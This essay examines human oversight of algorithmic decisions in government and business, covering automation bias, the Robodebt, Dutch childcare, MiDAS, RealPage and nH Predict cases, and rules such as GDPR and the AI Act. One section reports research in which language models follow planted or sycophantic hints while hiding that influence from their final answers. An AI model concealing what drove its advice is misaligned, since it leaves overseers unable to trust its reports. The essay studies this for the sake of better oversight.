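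If engineers improve the system until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are harmful, the reviewer, with the same skill, catches 4 of them and wrongly overrides about 50 others. Her review then does more good than harm only if a harmful recommendation does more than 12 times as much harm as a wrong override. The public is safer than before, but the reviewer contributes less to that safety.

The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether staff control the recommendations. If the agency told parliament that its staff overrode 68 recommendations last year, a committee would still need to know how many of those overrides were right and how many harmful recommendations the staff had accepted. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of both overridden and accepted recommendations to estimate those figures.

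### Harm that no single file reveals

In that example, a careful enough official could in principle have recognised all 50 harmful recommendations. But when the harm comes from the objective itself, she may find nothing wrong with any of the recommendations.

Suppose 600 people in the city and 400 in the region apply for the ministry's hundred training places. An official opens the file of a woman in the region. The system estimates that a place would raise her chance of finding work by 25 percentage points, compared with 30 for the applicants it accepted. The data are accurate and the estimate is sound, so the official confirms the rejection. The official does the same for the other 399 applicants from the region, so the region gets no places.

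A reviewer who caught every error would still miss the region's loss, because it appears only in a table of all 1,000 applicants and she checks individual files. If she did notice it, she could give the woman a place only by taking one from somebody in the city, and she could not change the weight that produced all 400 rejections. The doctors who barely corrected for the American hospital software were in much the same position. In such cases, Green advises changing the system so that it counts what matters, or ceasing to use it.

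A minister who reviews a whole policy is better placed, because she can ask what the objective leaves out. But the figures she sees may change her priorities. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested this on 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated decisions about bail and government loans for home improvements. Some saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. In the loans task, seeing the estimate made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. In the bail task, it made them react more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention. Green says people shift their priorities in this way without realising it.

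The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, though Green cites similar results from simulations with judges and law students. The finding matters for the proposal that a system should estimate consequences and leave ministers to weigh them. If a paper on the day centres gives hospital admissions to the nearest ten but mentions families in one vague sentence, the minister may decide on admissions alone while believing she considered both. The proposal works better if the system estimates both effects, or if the paper states prominently that nobody has estimated the effect on families.

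### Whether explanations help

Asking the system for an explanation may not help an official spot bad advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026), in a review of earlier research, reports that explanations can make people more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or not. Green cites a study in which people trusted a recommendation more because of an explanation that had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Language models may make this worse. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

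Sources are more useful than explanations because they let the reader check a claim instead of just giving her a reason to agree with it. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which links to sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. Suppose a system advises a minister to merge two tax offices and explains that larger offices process forms faster. That sounds plausible even if it is false, but if the system also links to the figures, an official can find out that they come from a country where everyone files online. Sources do less to reveal an omission, since a link to accurate processing times won't show that some pensioners can no longer reach an office.

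A language model's explanation may also omit what produced its advice, as Chen and colleagues found by adding hints to test questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best model did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in the earlier test.

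Models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint less often than others. They did so 53.9 per cent of the time for "sycophancy" hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. A minister who mentions that she favours a merger could therefore receive a recommendation to merge that is explained only in terms of efficiency.

The official's control also depends on which text she reads. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion to Young's study, distinguishes acknowledgements in a model's reasoning from those in its answer. Searching for telltale words, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. An official who receives only a polished summary would miss most of these acknowledgements.

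These figures are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and multiple-choice questions are very different from policy advice. He also cites researchers who think that written reasoning can help people catch problems even when it is incomplete. Instead of relying on the explanation, an official who suspects that the minister's preference affected the advice can ask the system again without mentioning the preference and see whether the recommendation changes.

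### What a reviewer needs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may override the system and train on cases where it was wrong. Overriding should not harm their careers, especially in an agency that measures how many cases they process. When they decide, they should be able to see the system's confidence, what drove its output and its limits. These recommendations are sensible, but some have much better evidence than others.

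The case for independent information is the strongest. The child-welfare staff had it and caught errors, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles mostly did not. For a cabinet, independent information would mean papers from people who have not seen the system's recommendation, including people who know the groups likely to lose out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure increase reliance on automated advice. An official who needs two hours to check a recommendation properly would need 2,000 hours to check 1,000 of them, more than most people work in a year. If her agency gives her that many each year and employs no other reviewer, it has decided that she will approve some without checking them properly.

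Officials need the authority to depart from a recommendation, but that authority doesn't achieve much alone. The judges in Green's survey had full power to depart from the scores and often used it badly. Staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a score but still resisted wrong ones, so a modest hurdle doesn't necessarily make review ineffective.

The evidence about penalties is less direct. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which people relied less on bad advice when checking it was more worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. These findings support penalising officials for careless agreement at least as much as for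 careless overrides. A government that assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt AI gives them the opposite incentive.

Requiring officials to form a view before they see the machine's recommendation may also help. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas. But a first view can lose much of its influence once the advice arrives. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw recommendations from two AI systems and then forecast again. They gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. If an official expects a policy to hurt 900 families and both systems predict 300, the same weighting would lower her estimate to 500. A forum could at least see from her original figure that she had been worried.

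Training can change how officials use a system. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. One got a language-model assistant and lessons in using it, one got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and one got only the general course. Judges who got the lessons used the assistant four times as much as those who got it with the general course. A district with median exposure to judges who got the lessons resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly.

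In the trial, the lessons steered judges towards asking the assistant to edit and summarise, and away from broad legal questions whose answers are harder to check. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, in about a fifth of requests, judges asked the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. Trained judges were more likely to decide for themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasons. A judge who works that way has no machine decision to check for flaws. The trial did not test whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

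### A test for senior decision-makers

None of these experiments tested ministers, whose position could make them better or worse at controlling a recommendation. They have advisers, opponents who look for mistakes and the power to ask for another option. But they also read about many subjects in little time and may have promised a result before they see the evidence. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* (behavioural public administration) and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* both name automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants and call for more research.

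A useful study would give senior officials realistic policy papers and ask for a provisional decision before showing them an AI system's recommendation. Some recommendations would rest on wrong data, and others would use accurate data but an objective that left out a group of people. The researchers could compare how often officials caught each fault and how often they rejected sound advice. They could also vary the time allowed and tell some participants that they would have to defend their decisions to former members of parliament.

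If officials caught the bad data but missed the omitted group, it would show that review catches errors but not badly chosen objectives. If officials who expected questions were much better at catching both problems, the case for relying on review would be considerably stronger, provided that real forums ask such questions.

Recruiting enough people would be difficult. If expecting questions raised the share of officials who noticed the omitted group from 40 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 95 officials in each arm of the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 190 would fill nearly eight cabinets of 25, so researchers would probably have to recruit mayors, agency heads and former ministers too. A government that already has an AI adviser could run a smaller trial by withholding the recommendation on a random half of its papers until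 each minister has written down what she would do and whom she expects that decision to hurt.

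## Do institutions impose consequences after harm?

People seem to check a machine's advice more carefully when they expect to be questioned about it, so it matters whether anyone questions them after something goes wrong. Three government systems and two commercial ones are documented well enough to study. All five are well known because a court, a journalist or a parliament eventually examined them, so they probably make consequences look more common than they are.

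### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme did not use machine learning. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the department used tax records that showed only their annual income. It divided that income by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned in every fortnight.

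Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under Robodebt, she would be treated as having failed to declare A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that officials had previously used legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements for people. Under Robodebt, people had to find these records themselves, sometimes years later. If they didn't provide them, the department applied the average, even if its letter had never reached them.

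The department had reason to expect this. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount an official would have calculated by hand, according to a summary of the later public inquiry released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A lawyer in the Department of Social Services also advised that year that averaging might not comply with the law. The March 2015 proposal to ministers left out any explicit mention of averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

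The Robodebt scheme failed even to save money. It was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). He said it had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had taken their own lives after being caught up in the scheme.

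Several institutions could have stopped Robodebt early. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, and the department continued the scheme. The department changed its approach only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which made 57 recommendations and referred some people to other bodies for possible action.

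The Australian Public Service Commission then found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. Only serving officials could be sanctioned, and four were, with penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The others had retired or resigned, although the commission thought some of their breaches might well have justified dismissal. Their main formal obligation is to disclose the finding, if asked, when they apply for public service work in the following five years.

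The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined in June 2024 to investigate six people referred to it over the robodebt scheme, saying that an investigation "would not add value in the public interest", as The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported. It reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how the commissioner had handled a conflict of interest. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that a deputy commissioner found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues in 2015 by saying the scheme would not involve income averaging, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators sent neither case to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

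The investigators cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to his colleagues and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison failed in his responsibility to ensure the Cabinet was properly informed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was deciding a different question, whether he had been dishonest, and it accepted that he had relied on his department's assurances. The proposal was one of 51 budget proposals in his portfolio, and ministers worked mainly from short summaries. By contrast, the Australian Public Service Commission's inquiry gave little weight to senior officials' claims that they were too busy to consider the risks. A minister who adopts an AI system's recommendation in a meeting with a crowded agenda could use Morrison's defence against a charge of corruption, but parliament could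 still ask why she had agreed to decide so much so quickly.

Victims waited longest for a resolution. The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million under a first settlement, which gave more than half the recipients less than A$300 each. Lawyers sought more after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence of officials' conduct, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

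### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim an allowance for most of the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority demanded the entire allowance back if a parent could not prove they had paid their full share. A mother who had received €9,000 and could not account for a payment of €200 might have to repay the full amount she had received.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation for a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether applicants had Dutch nationality. The model affected which files officials opened, but the rule on repaying benefits caused much of the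 harm, and some parents would have received demands they could never pay even if the model had been more accurate.

The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families, and two members of parliament and a group of journalists kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts for it.

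The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, had already resigned in 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had held the same post earlier, left politics when the cabinet resigned, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as Labour Party leader. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed a new government with the same four parties in 2022. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

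The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which the state paid out of public money. The government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials were still working through claims for further losses in 2025. Compensation has cost the state billions of euros, although the operation began as a way to protect public money.

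### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' and looked for signs of fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole period when they had worked for only part of it. It then sent the claimant questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

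Claimants had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times its value, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. A state review later examined 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 93 per cent were wrong. The system brought in tens of millions of dollars, so it looked successful to anyone who judged it by revenue.

The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, under pressure from lawyers, journalists and the federal government. It later refunded about $21 million, and its director moved to another post in 2017. Claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages. They sued in 2015 but spent seven years in court establishing that they could sue the state. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in their favour, four to three, in July 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

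### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Of the five cases, RealPage's comes closest to a system that did what its owners wanted while harming other people. The landlords wanted more revenue from their buildings, and many got it.

Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and can let all of them at $1,500 a month or 95 of them at $1,600. The higher rent brings in $152,000 instead of $150,000, so it is the better choice for maximizing rental income. Ninety-five tenants pay $100 more and five flats stand empty. If the building across the road kept its rents down, more tenants would move there. The landlord might then let only 90 flats at $1,600 and make only $144,000. So she gains from the higher rent only if her rivals raise theirs too.

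RealPage's software used competing landlords' private data on rents and vacancies to recommend rents. The news organisation ProPublica reported on this in October 2022, and tenants soon sued. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states also sued the company, which denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. White House economists put the average cost to tenants in affected flats at $70 a month, while the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated about $25. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords who used pricing software cut rents faster when demand was weak.

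More than two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay tenants about $141 million. That November, the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old, and accept a monitor. RealPage would not pay a federal fine or admit wrongdoing.

The RealPage case concerned how landlords shared information, because American competition law prohibits rivals from coordinating prices but generally allows a landlord to charge as much as tenants will pay. If RealPage's software had reached the same rents from public information alone, tenants would have suffered the same loss but had a much weaker legal claim. Nobody had to defend maximising revenue, and the proposed settlement would let the software continue to maximise it.

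### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, says the tool only guided staff and did not decide what the company would pay for. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction.

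The tool could harm patients even if its predictions were excellent. Suppose half the patients with a certain injury recover within 17 days. Seventeen days is then the best middle estimate, but if the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, the half who need longer lose their care too early.

Families of two patients who had died sued the insurer in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. After the insurer stopped paying for his care, his family paid for it themselves for about a year. The plaintiffs claim that the tool has an error rate of 90 per cent, because about nine in ten patients who appealed got the decision reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Of 10,000 patients whom the insurer refused, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, which is very weak evidence about the other 9,980. A right to appeal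 catches few mistakes when so few people use it.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, displaces state law. He allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, since its documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations are true. If the families win, UnitedHealth will be held liable for breaking a promise about who decides, so an insurer that made no such promise could use the same tool with less risk of losing on this argument.

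### The five cases together

| System | Did it do what its owners wanted? | Who acted | Organisation and victims | Individuals | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No: it lost A$565 million | Solicitor-General, Federal Court, Royal Commission, integrity bodies | Debts refunded or cancelled; settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | Four serving officials punished; two retired ones found corrupt; no prosecutions | 4 years to stop it, 11 to the corruption findings |
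| Dutch childcare benefits | It recovered money, but compensation cost far more | Parliament, journalists, data protection authority | Government resigned; at least €30,000 for each recognised parent | A junior minister resigned in 2019; other politicians left in 2021 | About 8 years from the model's introduction to the government's resignation |
| MiDAS | It collected money, mostly from wrong findings | State and federal officials, courts | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | Director moved to another post | 2 years to stop automated findings, 9 to the settlement |
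| RealPage | Largely yes | Justice Department, states, tenants' lawyers | About $141 million from landlords; proposed limits on data | No personal penalties in the main civil settlements | 3 years from exposure to the proposed federal settlement |
| nH Predict | Disputed | Federal court | Contract claims allowed to continue in 2025 | None from that ruling | 15 months from lawsuit to ruling |

### When a court has less to hold on to

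The three government cases show that institutions can respond to error and illegality, though slowly. They provide much less evidence about how institutions respond when a lawful and accurate policy does serious harm.

Suppose Australia's parliament had passed a law in 2015 that let the department collect records of each fortnight's earnings directly from employers. Suppose the new system had then correctly identified 400,000 people who were overpaid, usually because they misunderstood a form, and demanded the exact amount each owed, A$2,000 on average. Some would have gone without food to pay. The Solicitor-General would have had no reason to object, the tribunal would have upheld the debts and a class action would have failed. The people who argued that Robodebt was unlawful could still have argued that this scheme was cruel, but they would have had to persuade politicians instead of judges.

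The Dutch affair gives some idea of what might happen. Until October 2019, the Council of State held that the law required full repayment, and parents got little help from the courts, although the harm was the same before that date as after it. Parliament and the press did more for them. This is encouraging for those who rely on political forums, but it took years, and discrimination and withheld documents made the affair easier to attack.

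Australia's reforms address the legal problem most directly. Ministers' budget proposals must now state whether they need new legislation, and officials must attach any legal advice on the point. These rules would have made it much harder to hide the advice on averaging, but they would not have stopped the accurate scheme, because its lawyers would have approved it.

The Australian Public Service Commission came closer to judging the policy itself. Its report distinguishes whether a policy is legal ("can we?") from whether it is right ("should we?"). The reviewers found that few officials seemed to have thought about the scheme's effects on the public. Many cited their compliance with rules as evidence that they had acted ethically. An inquiry could also examine whether officials had considered the effects of a lawful system. But this one began only because Robodebt was unlawful and a Royal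 Commission had already exposed it, so it doesn't show that anyone would have investigated otherwise.

Politicians sometimes face consequences for lawful policies that work as designed. Britain's poll tax, introduced in England and Wales in 1990, charged most adults in an area the same amount whatever their income. It was legal, but critics objected to the principle. The tax caused riots and helped to end Margaret Thatcher's time as prime minister, although her party was also divided over Europe. Her successor replaced it. Protest was easier to organise because everyone received a bill and could compare it with a rich neighbour's. Similarly, hundreds of thousands of pupils in England received their exam grades on the same morning, and the government gave way within days. People who lose a training place or a day centre because of an objective they have never seen are much harder to organise.

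### Who pays

Organisations and taxpayers bore most of the consequences in these cases, which has some merit. A state, unlike an official, can afford to repay half a million people. A government that resigns also acknowledges a failure that built up under several ministers, when blaming one of them would be unfair.

Holding an institution responsible as a whole is a poor way to find out what each person did. Rutte's ministers resigned together, including some who had nothing to do with childcare benefits, and most of his coalition's voters stayed loyal. When an agency pays compensation, nobody has to explain why they ignored a warning. Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation also applies to Robodebt. Colleen Taylor, a frontline employee, told the head of her department what was wrong with the scheme, and blaming the institution doesn't distinguish her from colleagues who dismissed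 such concerns.

Consequences that arrive years later may not deter officials much. An official considering a scheme like Robodebt can expect praise for savings at the next budget, while any settlement will come out of somebody else's budget years later. When Justice Jonathan Beach approved the 2026 settlement, he criticised officials for being "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. Retirement insulated them further. Withnell had already left the public service by the time of the finding against him, eleven years after his misconduct.

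Speeding up the process could make it less fair. Respondents to the code of conduct inquiries needed time to get documents from archives, and some were ill. At the 2023 press conference, the minister Bill Shorten warned that neglecting proper process might let off the people victims wanted held to account. Changing the rules for officials who leave would involve a smaller trade-off. The Royal Commission recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former officials, and in 2024 parliament confirmed that the public service commissioner could investigate former heads of agencies. The commissioner used that power to find that two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had broken the code, but could not punish them.

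The two corruption findings also rested on deception, specifically what Withnell and Wilson concealed about averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption, and it accepted that two of Withnell's subordinates honestly believed averaging was nothing new. An official who openly proposes a harmful objective, records it accurately and gets a minister's signature would therefore have little to fear from an anti-corruption body. That is probably right, since people should not face corruption charges for bad judgement, but it means that parliament, superiors and voters have to judge such decisions.

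### Cases that would settle the point

None of the five cases shows a forum making a person answer for choosing the objective of a system that was lawful and accurate. Such a case would need a record of who chose the objective and what they knew about the people it left out. A forum would have to question that person about the choice, reject the justification and impose a consequence, such as a formal censure, the loss of a post or an order to change the objective. The liver committee's five-year limit would qualify if parliament made the committee defend it and then forced it to adopt a longer one, but not if the committee updated the formula on its own and nobody asked why it had kept the old one for so long.

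Researchers could test this by choosing systems from public registers of government algorithms that independent evaluators had found to be lawful, accurate and harmful to some group, then following each for several years. This would be fairer than studying more scandals, which come to light only when somebody pays attention. If researchers followed 30 systems and nobody was held accountable for any system's objective, the true rate of accountability could still be almost 10 per cent, but it would be hard to argue that existing institutions usually deal with such harm.

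Researchers would also need to track similar policies that officials designed without AI. If ministers had to answer for a third of those and almost none of the AI-shaped ones, the use of AI would probably be helping them avoid accountability. If they hardly ever had to answer for either, the problem would be how parliaments treat lawful but harmful policies, and better rules for AI would fix only a small part of it.

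## Can rules set beforehand keep responsibility with people?

Most of the officials whom Australia's public service commission faulted over Robodebt had retired or resigned by the time it ruled. Legislators hope to avoid such delays by deciding in advance who must examine a system, who must be able to stop it and who pays if it does harm. Many of these rules are recent, and the European Union (EU) has postponed some of its most demanding ones.

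### A person who can intervene

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by a specific law. Even then, people should have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human look at the decision and to contest it.

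In December 2023, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the German credit agency SCHUFA made it harder to evade Article 22 with a token human signature. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency cited trade secrecy and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score by saying it had decided nothing, leaving the applicant with a lender that didn't know how the score worked.

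Under the ruling, Article 22 can therefore apply to a recommendation even when a person formally makes the decision. But the court set no figure for how much reliance on a recommendation is too much, and a high rate of agreement alone would not show that officials were simply deferring to the system.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since relaxed it. A 2025 Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Huq lists the safeguards in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026. People can get information about the decision, make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 22C gives them none of these rights if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the system strongly influenced the outcome.

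Suppose a council's system recommends refusing a man a discount on his local tax, and an officer spends ten minutes on his file before agreeing. If those ten minutes count as meaningful human involvement, Article 22C doesn't entitle him to another review, and he has to rely on whatever ordinary appeal exists. The council will also have shown that its officer really contributed to the refusal, which makes her the obvious person to blame if it was wrong.

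The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, instead regulates how companies design systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, jobs or school places. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

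These provisions come much closer to what reviewers seem to need in experiments than a signature alone does. But the Act doesn't require deployers to test whether their reviewers catch errors, and Green found no such requirement in any of the policies he surveyed. Article 14 also concerns outputs and gives overseers no power to change the objective, so it would not have helped the official who confirmed all 400 of the region's rejections in the example of the hundred training places.

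### Questions to answer before use

An impact assessment examines and documents whom a system may harm, and what its owner will do about that, before the system goes into use. It could also cover the system's objective, which can still be changed at that stage.

Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The department answers a questionnaire on topics including people's rights, their health and whether the decision is reversible. The answers produce a risk score, which places the system on one of four levels, divided at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the maximum score. An expert must review systems at level II or above. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee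 of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

The department can lower its score by taking precautions. Suppose the maximum is 200 points and a system that screens visa applications scores 110, or 55 per cent, which puts it on level III. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. That leaves 93.5 points, or about 47 per cent, and the system drops to level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. With 79 per cent, the department would get no deduction. Officials, who fill in the questionnaire themselves, therefore have a strong incentive to add one more precaution, whether or not it protects anyone.

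The AI Act has its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27* requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use certain credit and insurance systems. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups this may affect, what harm they could suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. The deployer must then notify a regulator of the results, but doesn't need the regulator's approval.

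This assessment might have made the social affairs minister's officials think about relatives before she merged the day centres. But they could have listed relatives as an affected group and still concluded that no fundamental right was at stake, since giving up a job to look after a parent is hard to describe as a breach of such a right.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 27 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles. The duties for listed uses, such as benefits and employment, will apply from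 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

The Omnibus also lightens some duties. Deployers can now fill parts of the rights assessment with material from the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, and the EU's AI Office will write a template questionnaire. This will spare public bodies some duplicate work, but a data protection assessment starts from the people whose data a system processes, and the day-centre system had no data about relatives. Organisations also no longer have to ensure that their employees understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding.

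American federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which replaced the Biden administration's rules in April 2025. It applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training their operators and offering people a way to appeal. An agency is supposed to stop using a system that doesn't comply, though its chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The agency also judges whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, so it can conclude that the safeguards don't apply if it treats the output as one consideration among several.

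There is little evidence that any of these assessments prevents harm. A Dutch city provides one of the better tests, because it voluntarily took most of the recommended precautions and later let outsiders examine the results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also wanted to show that they had learned from the childcare benefits affair.

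Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not on their gender, nationality or age. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and the consultancy Deloitte and the city's own data protection bodies approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national algorithm register, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. The staff also got training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

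The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the project from the start. It persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued without its support.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculated several measures of fairness for the first version of the model.

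| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the fourth. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, but it was about values, and the elected city council had no vote on it. Its members learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

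The engineers corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, for example, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to applicants with a non-Western nationality. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But on the third measure in the table, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked how the model treated parents.

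In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying those worth investigating. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging people too low. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the new bias is harder to explain.

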